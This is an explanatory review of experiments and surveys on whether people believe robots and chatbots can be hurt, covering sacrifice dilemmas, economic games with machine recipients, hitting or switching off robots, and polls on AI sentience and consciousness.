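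A sacrifice doesn't prove that someone believes a robot can be hurt, because people also give things up to look kind in front of a researcher, to avoid feeling uncomfortable, or to protect expensive equipment. Someone who refuses may only think that the robot has no use for what is offered. The most useful experiments therefore change what people hear about the robot's feelings and check whether the sacrifice changes too.

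### Sacrificing a robot to save people

The greatest sacrifice in any of these studies is a human life, and it is hypothetical. A team led by Sari Nijssen and Markus Paulus asked people whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of anonymous people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot that the stories humanized to varying degrees, or a robot that was obviously a machine, according to a statement quoted by Boing Boing. Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) reports that people were less willing to sacrifice the robot when the story described it as having thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* adds that some people would endanger human lives out of concern for a robot.

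This is good evidence that a robot's described mind affects how people say they would treat it. But the description combined pain with thoughts and experiences, so it is hard to tell how much the pain mattered. Concern about suffering also doesn't fully explain why someone would refuse to sacrifice the robot. The people in danger can suffer too, and there are more of them, so someone who only added up the suffering would still sacrifice it. Many people think it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save several, and some participants may have applied the same rule to a robot that seemed enough like a person. That would fit the standing reading, even if they applied the rule because the robot seemed to have feelings.

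The participants gave up nothing, since any loss fell on imaginary strangers. In a later study by Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2021), *You, robot?*, which examined how attributing emotions to a robot affects sharing, children gave up something small but real: their own stickers. According to Radboud's *Adults, not children, prefer friendly looking robots* (2021), children were more willing to share with a robot if they thought it behaved like a human, and its appearance made little difference.

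However, a robot that behaves like a human may seem to want stickers as well as to have feelings. A child could share with it because it seems to want one, just as she would share with a classmate who isn't upset.

### Fair offers and generous offers

Economists use two games to separate generosity from caution. Suppose you have $10 and may offer any part of it to a robot. In the dictator game, the robot has to accept, so if you offer $2, you keep $8. In the ultimatum game, the robot may refuse, and then neither of you gets anything. If you expect it to refuse anything below $3, you would offer $3 even if you cared only about yourself, because you would keep the other $7. An offer in the dictator game is the better measure of generosity, though people may also give because they think the researcher expects it.

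In *Anthropomorphization of artificial agents leads to fair and strategic, but not altruistic behavior* (de Kleijn, van Es and colleagues, 2019), 136 students played the ultimatum game and the dictator game against a woman, a robot with a head and large eyes, a spider-like robot or a laptop. The opponent sat across from the student, and the machines neither moved nor spoke. In the ultimatum game, students offered all four opponents about the same share. In the dictator game, they gave the woman 45% of a €10 stake and the robot with the head 34%, the lowest share of any opponent.

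The students also rated how humanlike their opponent was, for example whether it could feel emotions, perceive objects or understand language. Those who gave higher ratings made larger offers in the ultimatum game, but the researchers found no such link in the dictator game. The best predictors of ultimatum offers were ratings of whether the opponent was ambitious, had a goal and understood language. These traits are closer to functional agency than to experience. This suggests that students were thinking more about whether the opponent might refuse a bad offer, or whether it was the sort of player one should treat fairly, than about whether a bad offer would hurt it.

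The paper's title makes the contrast between fairness and altruism sound more certain than it is. The published statistics imply that humanlikeness correlated at about 0.23 with offers in the ultimatum game and about 0.12 with offers in the dictator game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students played the ultimatum game eight times but the dictator game only once, so a single odd choice had more influence on the dictator results. The researchers also paid students only 18.75% of what they kept, so giving the robot 34% of €10 cost a student about 64 cents.

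Lee, Lucas and Gratch (2021), in *Comparing Mind Perception in Strategic Exchanges*, tested the effect of feelings more directly by changing the description of a machine. Some participants read that it "feels emotions" and others that it does not, and the researchers separately varied how well it could reason. In the dictator game, participants gave more to a machine described as having feelings. In the ultimatum game, both feelings and reasoning ability increased offers. We would expect this if people are generous to a machine partly because they think it feels, and bargain more carefully with one they think is clever.

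Participants may also have taken the description as a hint about how to behave, and people can follow a hint like that without believing the description. Generosity can increase without any description of feelings. In *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior*, participants watched one robot help another. Those who watched from the viewpoint of the robot receiving help were later more generous to a robot than those who watched from the helper's viewpoint, but they were no more generous to another participant.

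How fairly people treat a machine also depends on how it behaves. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played games in which they could either cooperate with an agent run by a large language model or take advantage of it. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as people cooperate with one another, but less with selfish agents or agents designed to be cooperative. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, as human players did, but still established cooperation as the norm. As in the ball games, people may follow such a norm without thinking that the agent would mind if they didn't.

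### How the question changes the gift

In *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026) asked 451 students in India and the Netherlands how much money they would give to each of 18 robots, including a robot dog, a surgical robot and the lifelike humanoid Sophia. Students gave away about 48% of the money when it was imaginary and about 35% when they could really lose money. In a final version, also with real money, they first had to say whether they wanted to give the robot anything. They said yes 39% of the time, and the average gift fell to 18%.

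An extra yes-or-no question cut giving by about half, although it gave students no new information about what the robots could feel. Many students in the earlier versions probably gave because they felt expected to enter an amount in the box. People give other humans about 28% to 30% on average in dictator games, so it would be strange to conclude that the students who gave robots 35% cared more about robots than people usually care about one another.

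Students gave most to the robots they liked. One score combined how friendly and how creepy a robot seemed with whether students liked it and wanted to touch or own it. This score predicted gifts more than twice as strongly as a score for humanlikeness, which included whether the robot seemed able to feel emotions. People may give to a robot they like much as they spend money on a favourite car. But humanlikeness still predicted gifts to some extent after the researchers accounted for liking, so beliefs about feelings could have contributed a little.

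### Who gets the machine's money

A robot can't spend €10, so participants have to guess what will happen to it. In *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers*, Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) note that gifts to computers might mean some players are simply confused. Players who give may also suspect that a person will get the money. To test how much this matters, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, told participants different things about who would receive a machine's earnings. Each of 899 participants made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for the participant. These are the shares of choices that favoured the other player:

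| Other player | Who received its money | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | That person | 30% |
| Machine | An uninvolved person | 24% |
| Machine | The programmer | 24% |
| Machine | Participants were not told | 14% |
| Machine | The machine kept it | 13% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9% |

Most of the generosity towards machines disappeared when no human stood to gain. Some of what remained was probably a dislike of waste, because participants could sometimes help the machine earn more than they themselves lost. When generosity didn't increase the combined earnings and no human benefited, they chose it only 3% to 5% of the time.

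Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much participants who were already ahead would give up to increase the other player's earnings by £1. They would give up about 53 pence for a human and 31 pence for a human who received a machine's earnings, but practically nothing for a machine alone. So people who are better off than a machine don't seem to mind the inequality enough to pay to reduce it, though they could still call it unfair on the imbalance reading.

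It is also weak evidence about whether they think machines can be hurt. In a survey that von Schenk and colleagues cite, people rated how much machines need or desire money at 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans. So a person could give a machine no money in this game and still pay to stop someone from tormenting it.

After the game, 42% of the participants who weren't told where the money went said that nobody received it. Among 150 people who read the same instructions but had no money at stake, only 18% thought so. Players apparently had a motive to believe that keeping the money hurt no one, so it is risky to infer people's beliefs from what they give up. Someone who keeps the money may have decided that the machine doesn't matter only after seeing what generosity would cost.

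### Hitting a robot

In 2015, Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to watch a Hexbug, a small insect-like toy robot, and then hit it. Participants who had first learned the robot's name or heard a story that gave it lifelike qualities hesitated significantly more before hitting it than those who hadn't. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh describes the experiment in *Why Care About Robots?* (2018).

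A name doesn't make a toy any more capable of pain, so participants may have hesitated because of a feeling they wouldn't have defended if asked. They may also have assumed that someone who names a robot is fond of it and would be sorry to see it broken. Hesitating takes only a few seconds. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they did it.

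People have also kept punishing a robot that seemed to be in pain. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were giving a learner electric shocks for wrong answers. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a robot as the learner. Participants felt compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human learner. If they had believed that the robot was suffering as a person would, at least some of them would probably have refused. Their discomfort shows that people can feel bad for a robot without being willing to defy anyone on its behalf. They may also have trusted that the researchers wouldn't let them ruin an expensive robot.

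### Switching off a robot that objects

In Horstmann and colleagues' own experiment, each of 85 participants, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao begged 43 of them not to, saying it was scared that "it will not brighten up again". Thirteen of those 43 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection.

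The researchers asked all 14 why they had left Nao on. Eight felt sorry for it because of its fear, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two wondered whether the conversation would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Some gave more than one reason.

The two most common reasons suggest different beliefs. Someone who wants to spare Nao from fear treats it as something that can suffer. One 21-year-old wrote that a good person doesn't want to put "anything or anyone" in a position to experience fear. Someone who respects Nao's will may be granting it a say in what happens to it, whether or not being switched off would feel bad. That is closer to the standing reading and the respect for autonomy that Mogensen describes.

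But only eight of the 43 people who heard the plea, about one in five, said they had spared Nao out of pity. Even these eight may not have been willing to make a sacrifice, since they gave up nothing by leaving it on. Nao had also told people why they should spare it, as Robovie had done when it complained about the closet. Thirty people switched Nao off after hearing it say it was afraid. Some of them may have believed it but thought its fear was groundless, like a child's fear of the dark, or may have taken the invitation to switch it off as a request. On average, participants rated the invitation almost exactly halfway between a request and a free choice.

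Among those who switched Nao off, people who had heard it object waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for the others. Half of the participants had met a friendly Nao that joked about pizza and said it was looking forward to its birthday, and the rest had met a businesslike one that only recorded their answers. When Nao objected, people took 14.4 seconds to switch off the businesslike version and 6.2 seconds to switch off the friendly one, which doesn't fit the idea that they waited out of concern for the robot.

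Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people hesitated because a sudden plea didn't fit the cold machine they had been talking to. Some participants in the Hexbug experiment might have hesitated for a similar reason, since being told to hit a toy after hearing its life story is odd. If hesitation reflected belief in the robot's feelings, the friendly Nao should have caused more of it. Friendliness also made no reliable difference to whether people left Nao on. People did like the friendly version more, and those who liked Nao more felt more stressed afterwards.

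### Changing beliefs about robot minds

Researchers have to change people's belief in robot minds to find out whether it makes them treat robots better. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tried this with 200 people. Each watched a video of a professor arguing that robots could or could not have a conscious mind, then wrote about why the argument was probably true. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds averaged 6.36 in the group told they could and 3.02 in the group told they could not.

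People who had watched the first video also said they would be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by a humanoid robot, and were more interested in having one as a companion. Participants then chose which of two organizations would receive a dollar from the researchers. The researchers described the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots as working to advance humanlike robots, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as working to prevent them. Of those who had watched the first video, 50% chose the pro-robot organization, compared with 40% of those who had watched the second, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.201).

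Because participants were randomly assigned to the videos, we can be confident that the videos caused the differences in stated belief and comfort. It is unclear whether they affected the donation. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, and the results are compatible with anything from a drop of 4 points to a rise of 24.

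Even a clear effect on donations would have been weak evidence that participants believed robots could be hurt. The dollar wasn't their own, and they were choosing whether to promote humanlike robots rather than whether to protect one. Someone who became convinced that robots could suffer might reasonably want fewer of them. People who have just written in favour of robot minds may also want their next answers to sound consistent.

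Another experiment in the same paper suggests that how people use robots can also influence what they believe about them. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants to imagine robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, and analysed the answers of 519 people. Some read nothing more, some read that the robots eventually wear out and die, and some read that people send them to work in radioactive mines, where the radiation kills them early.

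On a scale from 0 to 100, readers who learned about the mines rated the robots' ability to understand harm at 40, compared with 47 for those who read nothing more and 49 for those who read that the robots wear out. Their moral concern for the robots was 35, compared with 51 and 49 in the other two groups. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots a mind to avoid feeling bad about using them. But these readers, like Wieringa's, weren't the ones harming the robots, and they may instead have assumed that engineers wouldn't build a robot for such work if it could understand what was happening to it. The lower ratings for understanding harm accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the drop in moral concern.

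If people adjust their beliefs to suit what they want from a machine, a study that measures sacrifice and belief at the same time will make the two look more closely connected than they are. A participant who decides to keep her money can also decide that the robot feels nothing. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about the robot's feelings several days before mentioning any sacrifice. De Freitas and colleagues did something similar in another experiment, measuring people's general attitudes to robots two days before the main survey.

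The payment should also buy something the robot could plausibly want. For example, after a game in which two people ignore a robot, participants could pay 50 cents of their own money either to give it the throws it missed or to have an engineer remove any unpleasantness it felt, without changing the score. Someone who thinks only that the robot was owed its turns should prefer the throws, while someone mainly worried about its feelings has a reason to pay the engineer.

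## Surveys on whether chatbots and other AI systems have feelings

People who could lose money by being generous to a machine have a motive to decide that it feels nothing. Survey respondents have no money at stake, so surveys may be a better guide to what people believe. A spectator who thinks that no present machine can feel can't sincerely think that exclusion hurt a real robot. If few people think that any AI system feels something, few can hold the suffering reading about a real robot, though they might still hold it about an imaginary one like George.

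### How many people think such systems exist now

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. It defines subjective experience as having a first-person point of view on the world. Its examples include perceiving, such as seeing and hearing, and feeling, such as pleasure and pain.

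The public's median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 5%, and the researchers' was 1%. The averages were higher (16% and 12%) because a minority gave much larger numbers. If more than about 31% of the public had answered 50% or higher, their average would have been above 16%, so more than two thirds of the public thought that AI systems probably had no subjective experience.

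Even fewer may have thought that a machine could feel pleasure or pain, since a system that only saw colours would fit the definition. In the Jimmy experiments, non-philosophers tended to say that the robot saw red but not that it felt pain.

Both groups gave higher estimates for later years. The public's median was 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, and the researchers' was 25% and 70%. The public also gave a median chance of 25% that AI systems will never have subjective experience. Other respondents had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the median in both groups was 2050. That is much earlier than the first set of answers suggests, perhaps because this version of the question didn't let people answer "never".

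Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, far above the 5% chance they gave that current systems have it. By that standard, most people have little reason to think anyone can wrong a current AI system by making it feel bad.

Respondents gave only moderate support to protecting an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience. More agreed than disagreed that it should receive respect and legal protection, but support for protecting its welfare was much lower than for animals or the environment, and closer to that for businesses. Respondents were divided on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake, so some people could believe that a robot has experiences without regarding it as a moral patient.

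The Sentience Institute, a US research organization, has asked a simpler question in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which began in 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the third wave, from November and December 2024. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults, 17% said that sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% said that they don't and 38% weren't sure. Sentience usually means the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience, so this question comes closer to whether a machine can be hurt. Asked whether sentient AIs are possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure.

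AIMS also asks people to rate the mental capacities of existing AIs on sliders from 0 to 100. The average across these capacities was 46 in the same sample. This can't be compared directly with the 17%, because it combines emotions and feelings with abilities such as thinking analytically. People can credit a machine with analysis without thinking that it feels anything, so the average can rise without any change in beliefs about feelings. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found that Americans saw more mind in AIs in 2023 than in 2021, and it singled out the ability to think analytically.

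### Ratings of ChatGPT

The best-known figure on this subject seems to contradict these surveys. In the summer of 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 100, and 67% chose a number above 1. Live Science presented this as a belief held by most users in its headline, "Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'". But Colombatto explained in Imprint, her university's student newspaper, that the 67% ranged from people who attributed "a little bit of consciousness" to ChatGPT to people who thought it was as conscious as a human.

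In a follow-up experiment, reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) gave the same scale to 410 US adults in July and August 2024. This time 43% chose 1, labelled "clearly does not have conscious experiences". The other 57%, again a majority, gave higher ratings, but the median rating was only 6 and the average was 22.

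Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 specific mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, averaged 59. The ten related to experience, including fear, guilt and resentment, averaged 12. Resentment is probably the nearest thing to hurt feelings in any of these surveys, since people usually resent being slighted. The earlier study had also found that people credited ChatGPT with far more intelligence than emotion, and people saw Kismet in a similar way in 2007.

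The rating for consciousness was nearly twice the average for experience, so some people seem to think ChatGPT is a little conscious without feeling much. A spectator with that view could think a robot was aware of being left out but not upset by it.

In Colombatto and Fleming's first study, people who used ChatGPT and similar tools more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT. Using a chatbot might lead people to see it as conscious, or people who already see it that way might enjoy using it more. Colombatto and colleagues cite one study that supports the first explanation, in which reading as few as three answers from a language model led people to attribute more mental capacities to it.

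However, other comparisons make it doubtful that familiarity with chatbots generally leads people to believe they are conscious. The share of participants who denied that ChatGPT had any consciousness rose from 33% in one study to 43% in another about a year later, while chatbots were becoming more common. The second study added a task in which participants received advice said to come from ChatGPT, but this doesn't explain the increase, because those who did the task before rating ChatGPT's consciousness gave slightly higher ratings.

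The 2024 AIMS wave also included 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They were much more likely than the national sample to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64% against 29%), but less likely to say that sentient AIs exist (11% against 17%). Prolific users also differ from the public in other ways, such as being less religious. But if talking to chatbots were the main reason people believe chatbots have feelings, we would expect the Prolific group to be more likely to say that sentient AIs exist.

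In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a larger survey in Poland, an even higher share of respondents (74% of 1,736) chose a number above the minimum. The abstract describes this as attributing "at least minimal consciousness", but a respondent could choose 2 just because they weren't certain that ChatGPT has none. Older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical.

### What newer research adds

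The representative AIMS figures are now two years old, and a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026 found that about half of US adults use chatbots. Newer polls do little to update the AIMS figures on belief in AI feelings. In Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68% of 1,000 Americans agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". Anyone who thinks that dogs have feelings has a reason to agree, so the result is almost no evidence of how many people think that robots do.

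The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,585 registered US voters in June. Of these, 77% said that AI should always be a tool under human control, 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% weren't sure. Among people aged 18 to 29, 21% supported eventual rights. The question wasn't about feelings, and someone could oppose legal rights for a machine but still believe that it feels something, just as most people think that a cow can suffer but few would call it a legal person.

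Studies from 2026 also suggest that what a chatbot writes affects how conscious it seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey about conversations with language models, in which a model seemed more conscious when it expressed emotion or reflected on its own thinking. Apparent knowledge mattered less. But respondents disagreed about what these signs meant, and a remark that made the model seem more conscious to some people made it seem less so to others. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, admissions such as "I might be wrong" and references to the model's own past have a similar effect.

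If emotional expression makes chatbots seem more conscious, a chatbot that says a remark hurt its feelings might seem more capable of being hurt. But no published experiment appears to have tested this by comparing a chatbot that says it is hurt with one that is treated the same way but doesn't complain. None of these surveys appears to include a question about whether insulting a chatbot hurts its feelings, or whether giving it less than a person is unfair to it. The closest AIMS items concern torture, exploitation and cruelty, which are much more serious than leaving a player out of a ball game.

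The closest evidence comes from people who use companion chatbots. Researchers found that some users of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, felt guilty about causing the chatbot's "death" by deleting the app, or about not giving it enough emotional support. The second kind of guilt suggests that they thought the chatbot needed something from them. But they had chosen an app designed to provide companionship, and people's feelings can conflict with their beliefs, as when viewers felt sorry for a broken robot they knew had no feelings.

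### Which features raise moral concern

Surveys that ask directly about feelings can't show how much people rely on signs of emotion when they judge how to treat a machine. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, measured this in the experiment where all 11 features of artificial beings affected how wrong 1,163 people thought it was to harm them. It was a conjoint experiment, so participants chose between descriptions that differed in several ways at once, and the researchers worked out how much each difference affected the choice. This is one of the pairs:

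| Feature | First being | Second being |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human control | To a great extent | To a great extent |
| Uses intelligence to achieve goals | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Acts on moral judgments | Not at all | Somewhat |
| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent | Somewhat |
| Has a complex program | Somewhat | Not at all |
| Purpose | Subject of scientific experiments | Social companionship |
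| Body | Robot-like | Human-like |

Participants saw 13 pairs of beings and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description included seven of the 11 features. Because the features were assigned at random, the effect of a feature is how much more often people chose beings that had it than beings that didn't.

In this pair, the second being gains about 11 percentage points for its moral judgment, 9 for its more human body and 8 for its purpose. It loses 8 points for cooperating less and about 5 for its simpler program. If these effects simply add up, roughly 65% of people would choose the second being.

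People were 22 points more likely to choose a being that expressed emotions "to a great extent" than one that did so "not at all." The same difference in cooperation raised the likelihood by 18 points, and in autonomy by 11. Having a human-like body raised it by 16 points compared with having no body.

We would expect this result if people care about machines that seem able to suffer, but other results fit that explanation less well. Acting on moral judgments had a slightly larger effect than expressing emotions (24 points), although a being can judge right and wrong without suffering. That result also conflicts with moral typecasting, which predicts that a moral agent should seem less like a victim. Trying to avoid damage, as an animal in pain does, added only 12 points.

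Ladak, Harris and Anthis suggest that people see AI as a threat and give the most moral consideration to systems that show good intentions. If so, people may value emotional expression partly because it makes a machine seem friendly.

The researchers wrote "expresses emotions" rather than "feels emotions" because some people think that machines can't feel. A participant with that view could still choose the emotional being because it seemed more like a person. In a follow-up with 20 people, almost half said they had chosen beings because of features that made them seem more human. They generally understood harm to include psychological as well as physical damage.

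Participants also had to choose one being from every pair, so someone who saw nothing wrong with harming either would have produced the same kind of data as someone who cared about both. The experiment therefore shows what makes one machine matter more to people than another, but not whether they think any machine matters.

The researchers asked participants whether artificial beings could ever experience pain or pleasure, but they didn't use the answers in their main analysis. If emotional expression affected the choices of people who answered "definitely not" as much as it affected other people's, its effect couldn't depend on the belief that machines can suffer. The team has published its data, so other researchers could check this.

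### What a "yes" means

The surveys give very different impressions of how common belief in AI feelings is, largely because they ask different questions and count different answers:

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues, US public | How likely is it that AI systems have subjective experience now? | Median of 5% |
| AIMS 2024, national sample | Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 17% yes, 38% not sure |
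| AIMS 2024, Prolific sample | Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 11% yes, 25% not sure |
| Colombatto and colleagues, US adults on Prolific | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 57% above 1, median of 6 |
| Polish survey | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 74% above 1 |
| Verasight, US adults | Do non-human entities such as animals, nature or robots experience feelings? | 68% agree |

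The two Prolific samples are the most useful to compare because both were of US adults surveyed in the second half of 2024. In one, 57% rated ChatGPT's consciousness above 1, the lowest score. In the AIMS sample, only 36% said that sentient AIs exist or that they weren't sure, even though the question covered every robot and AI and so should have been easier to say yes to. People may set a higher standard for "sentient" than for "conscious", but much of the gap probably comes from people who would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question but still choose a low number above 1 on a scale.

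A low number on the scale is also ambiguous. Someone who gives a rating of 20 could think that ChatGPT is slightly conscious, or that there is a small chance it is fully conscious. Dreksler and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a probability. Researchers using the scale could also ask how confident respondents are, to separate those who firmly believe it has faint feelings from those who merely can't rule them out.

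The "not sure" answers are a large part of the result. In the national AIMS sample, more than twice as many people were unsure whether sentient AIs exist as said they do. Someone who is unsure could still hold the cautious version of the suffering reading. If a survey only lets these people answer yes or no, either belief or denial will look more common than it is.

A "yes" in a survey may not mean that the person believes a chatbot is conscious, since people can give the same answer for other reasons. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say that a chatbot is conscious. Some people may give the answer they think the survey expects, or show loyalty to fellow enthusiasts. Others may be imagining a companion because that makes the conversation more enjoyable. Someone might also treat a chatbot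 as conscious to be on the safe side, without judging that it is.

Peters notes that some US conservatives called Barack Obama the "antichrist" but didn't behave as people would if they thought the antichrist had become president. Researchers could similarly ask what else people would expect to be true if a chatbot had feelings, such as whether it would suffer if users insulted it all day. People can also deny a belief that their reactions seem to reveal. For example, Peters says someone might sincerely say that a chatbot isn't conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that people attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them.

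People's guesses about what others believe could also affect their answers. Dreksler and colleagues asked their two groups to guess the median forecasts, and both tended to think others expected AI subjective experience sooner than others actually did. Respondents who overestimate how many people take AI feelings seriously may feel more comfortable saying yes, or may say yes to fit in. Researchers could look for this effect by asking people both what they believe and what they think most others believe, although the two answers could also be linked because people assume that others think as they do.

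Agreement that AI deserves respect is even weaker evidence of belief in its feelings. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that 71% of people agreed with an AIMS item about respect for sentient AIs, and 56% agreed with one about respect for all AIs. If about 17% of these people thought that sentient AIs exist, as in the 2024 national sample, at least 39% supported respect for all AIs without saying that any AI is sentient.

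Most of that 39% could have been unsure whether AIs feel anything, rather than certain that they don't. In 2024, 45% of people said that sentient AIs don't exist, and about 44% didn't agree with the item about respect for all AIs. These could be nearly all the same people, so the percentages don't prove that many who deny AI sentience want AIs to receive respect. To find out, researchers would need to compare each person's answers to both questions.

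Those who do give both answers may be thinking of people's manners (the norm reading) or of what the system itself has earned (the standing reading). A survey could distinguish these readings by asking whether it would matter how a person spoke to a chatbot if nobody else ever heard and it didn't change the person's manners.
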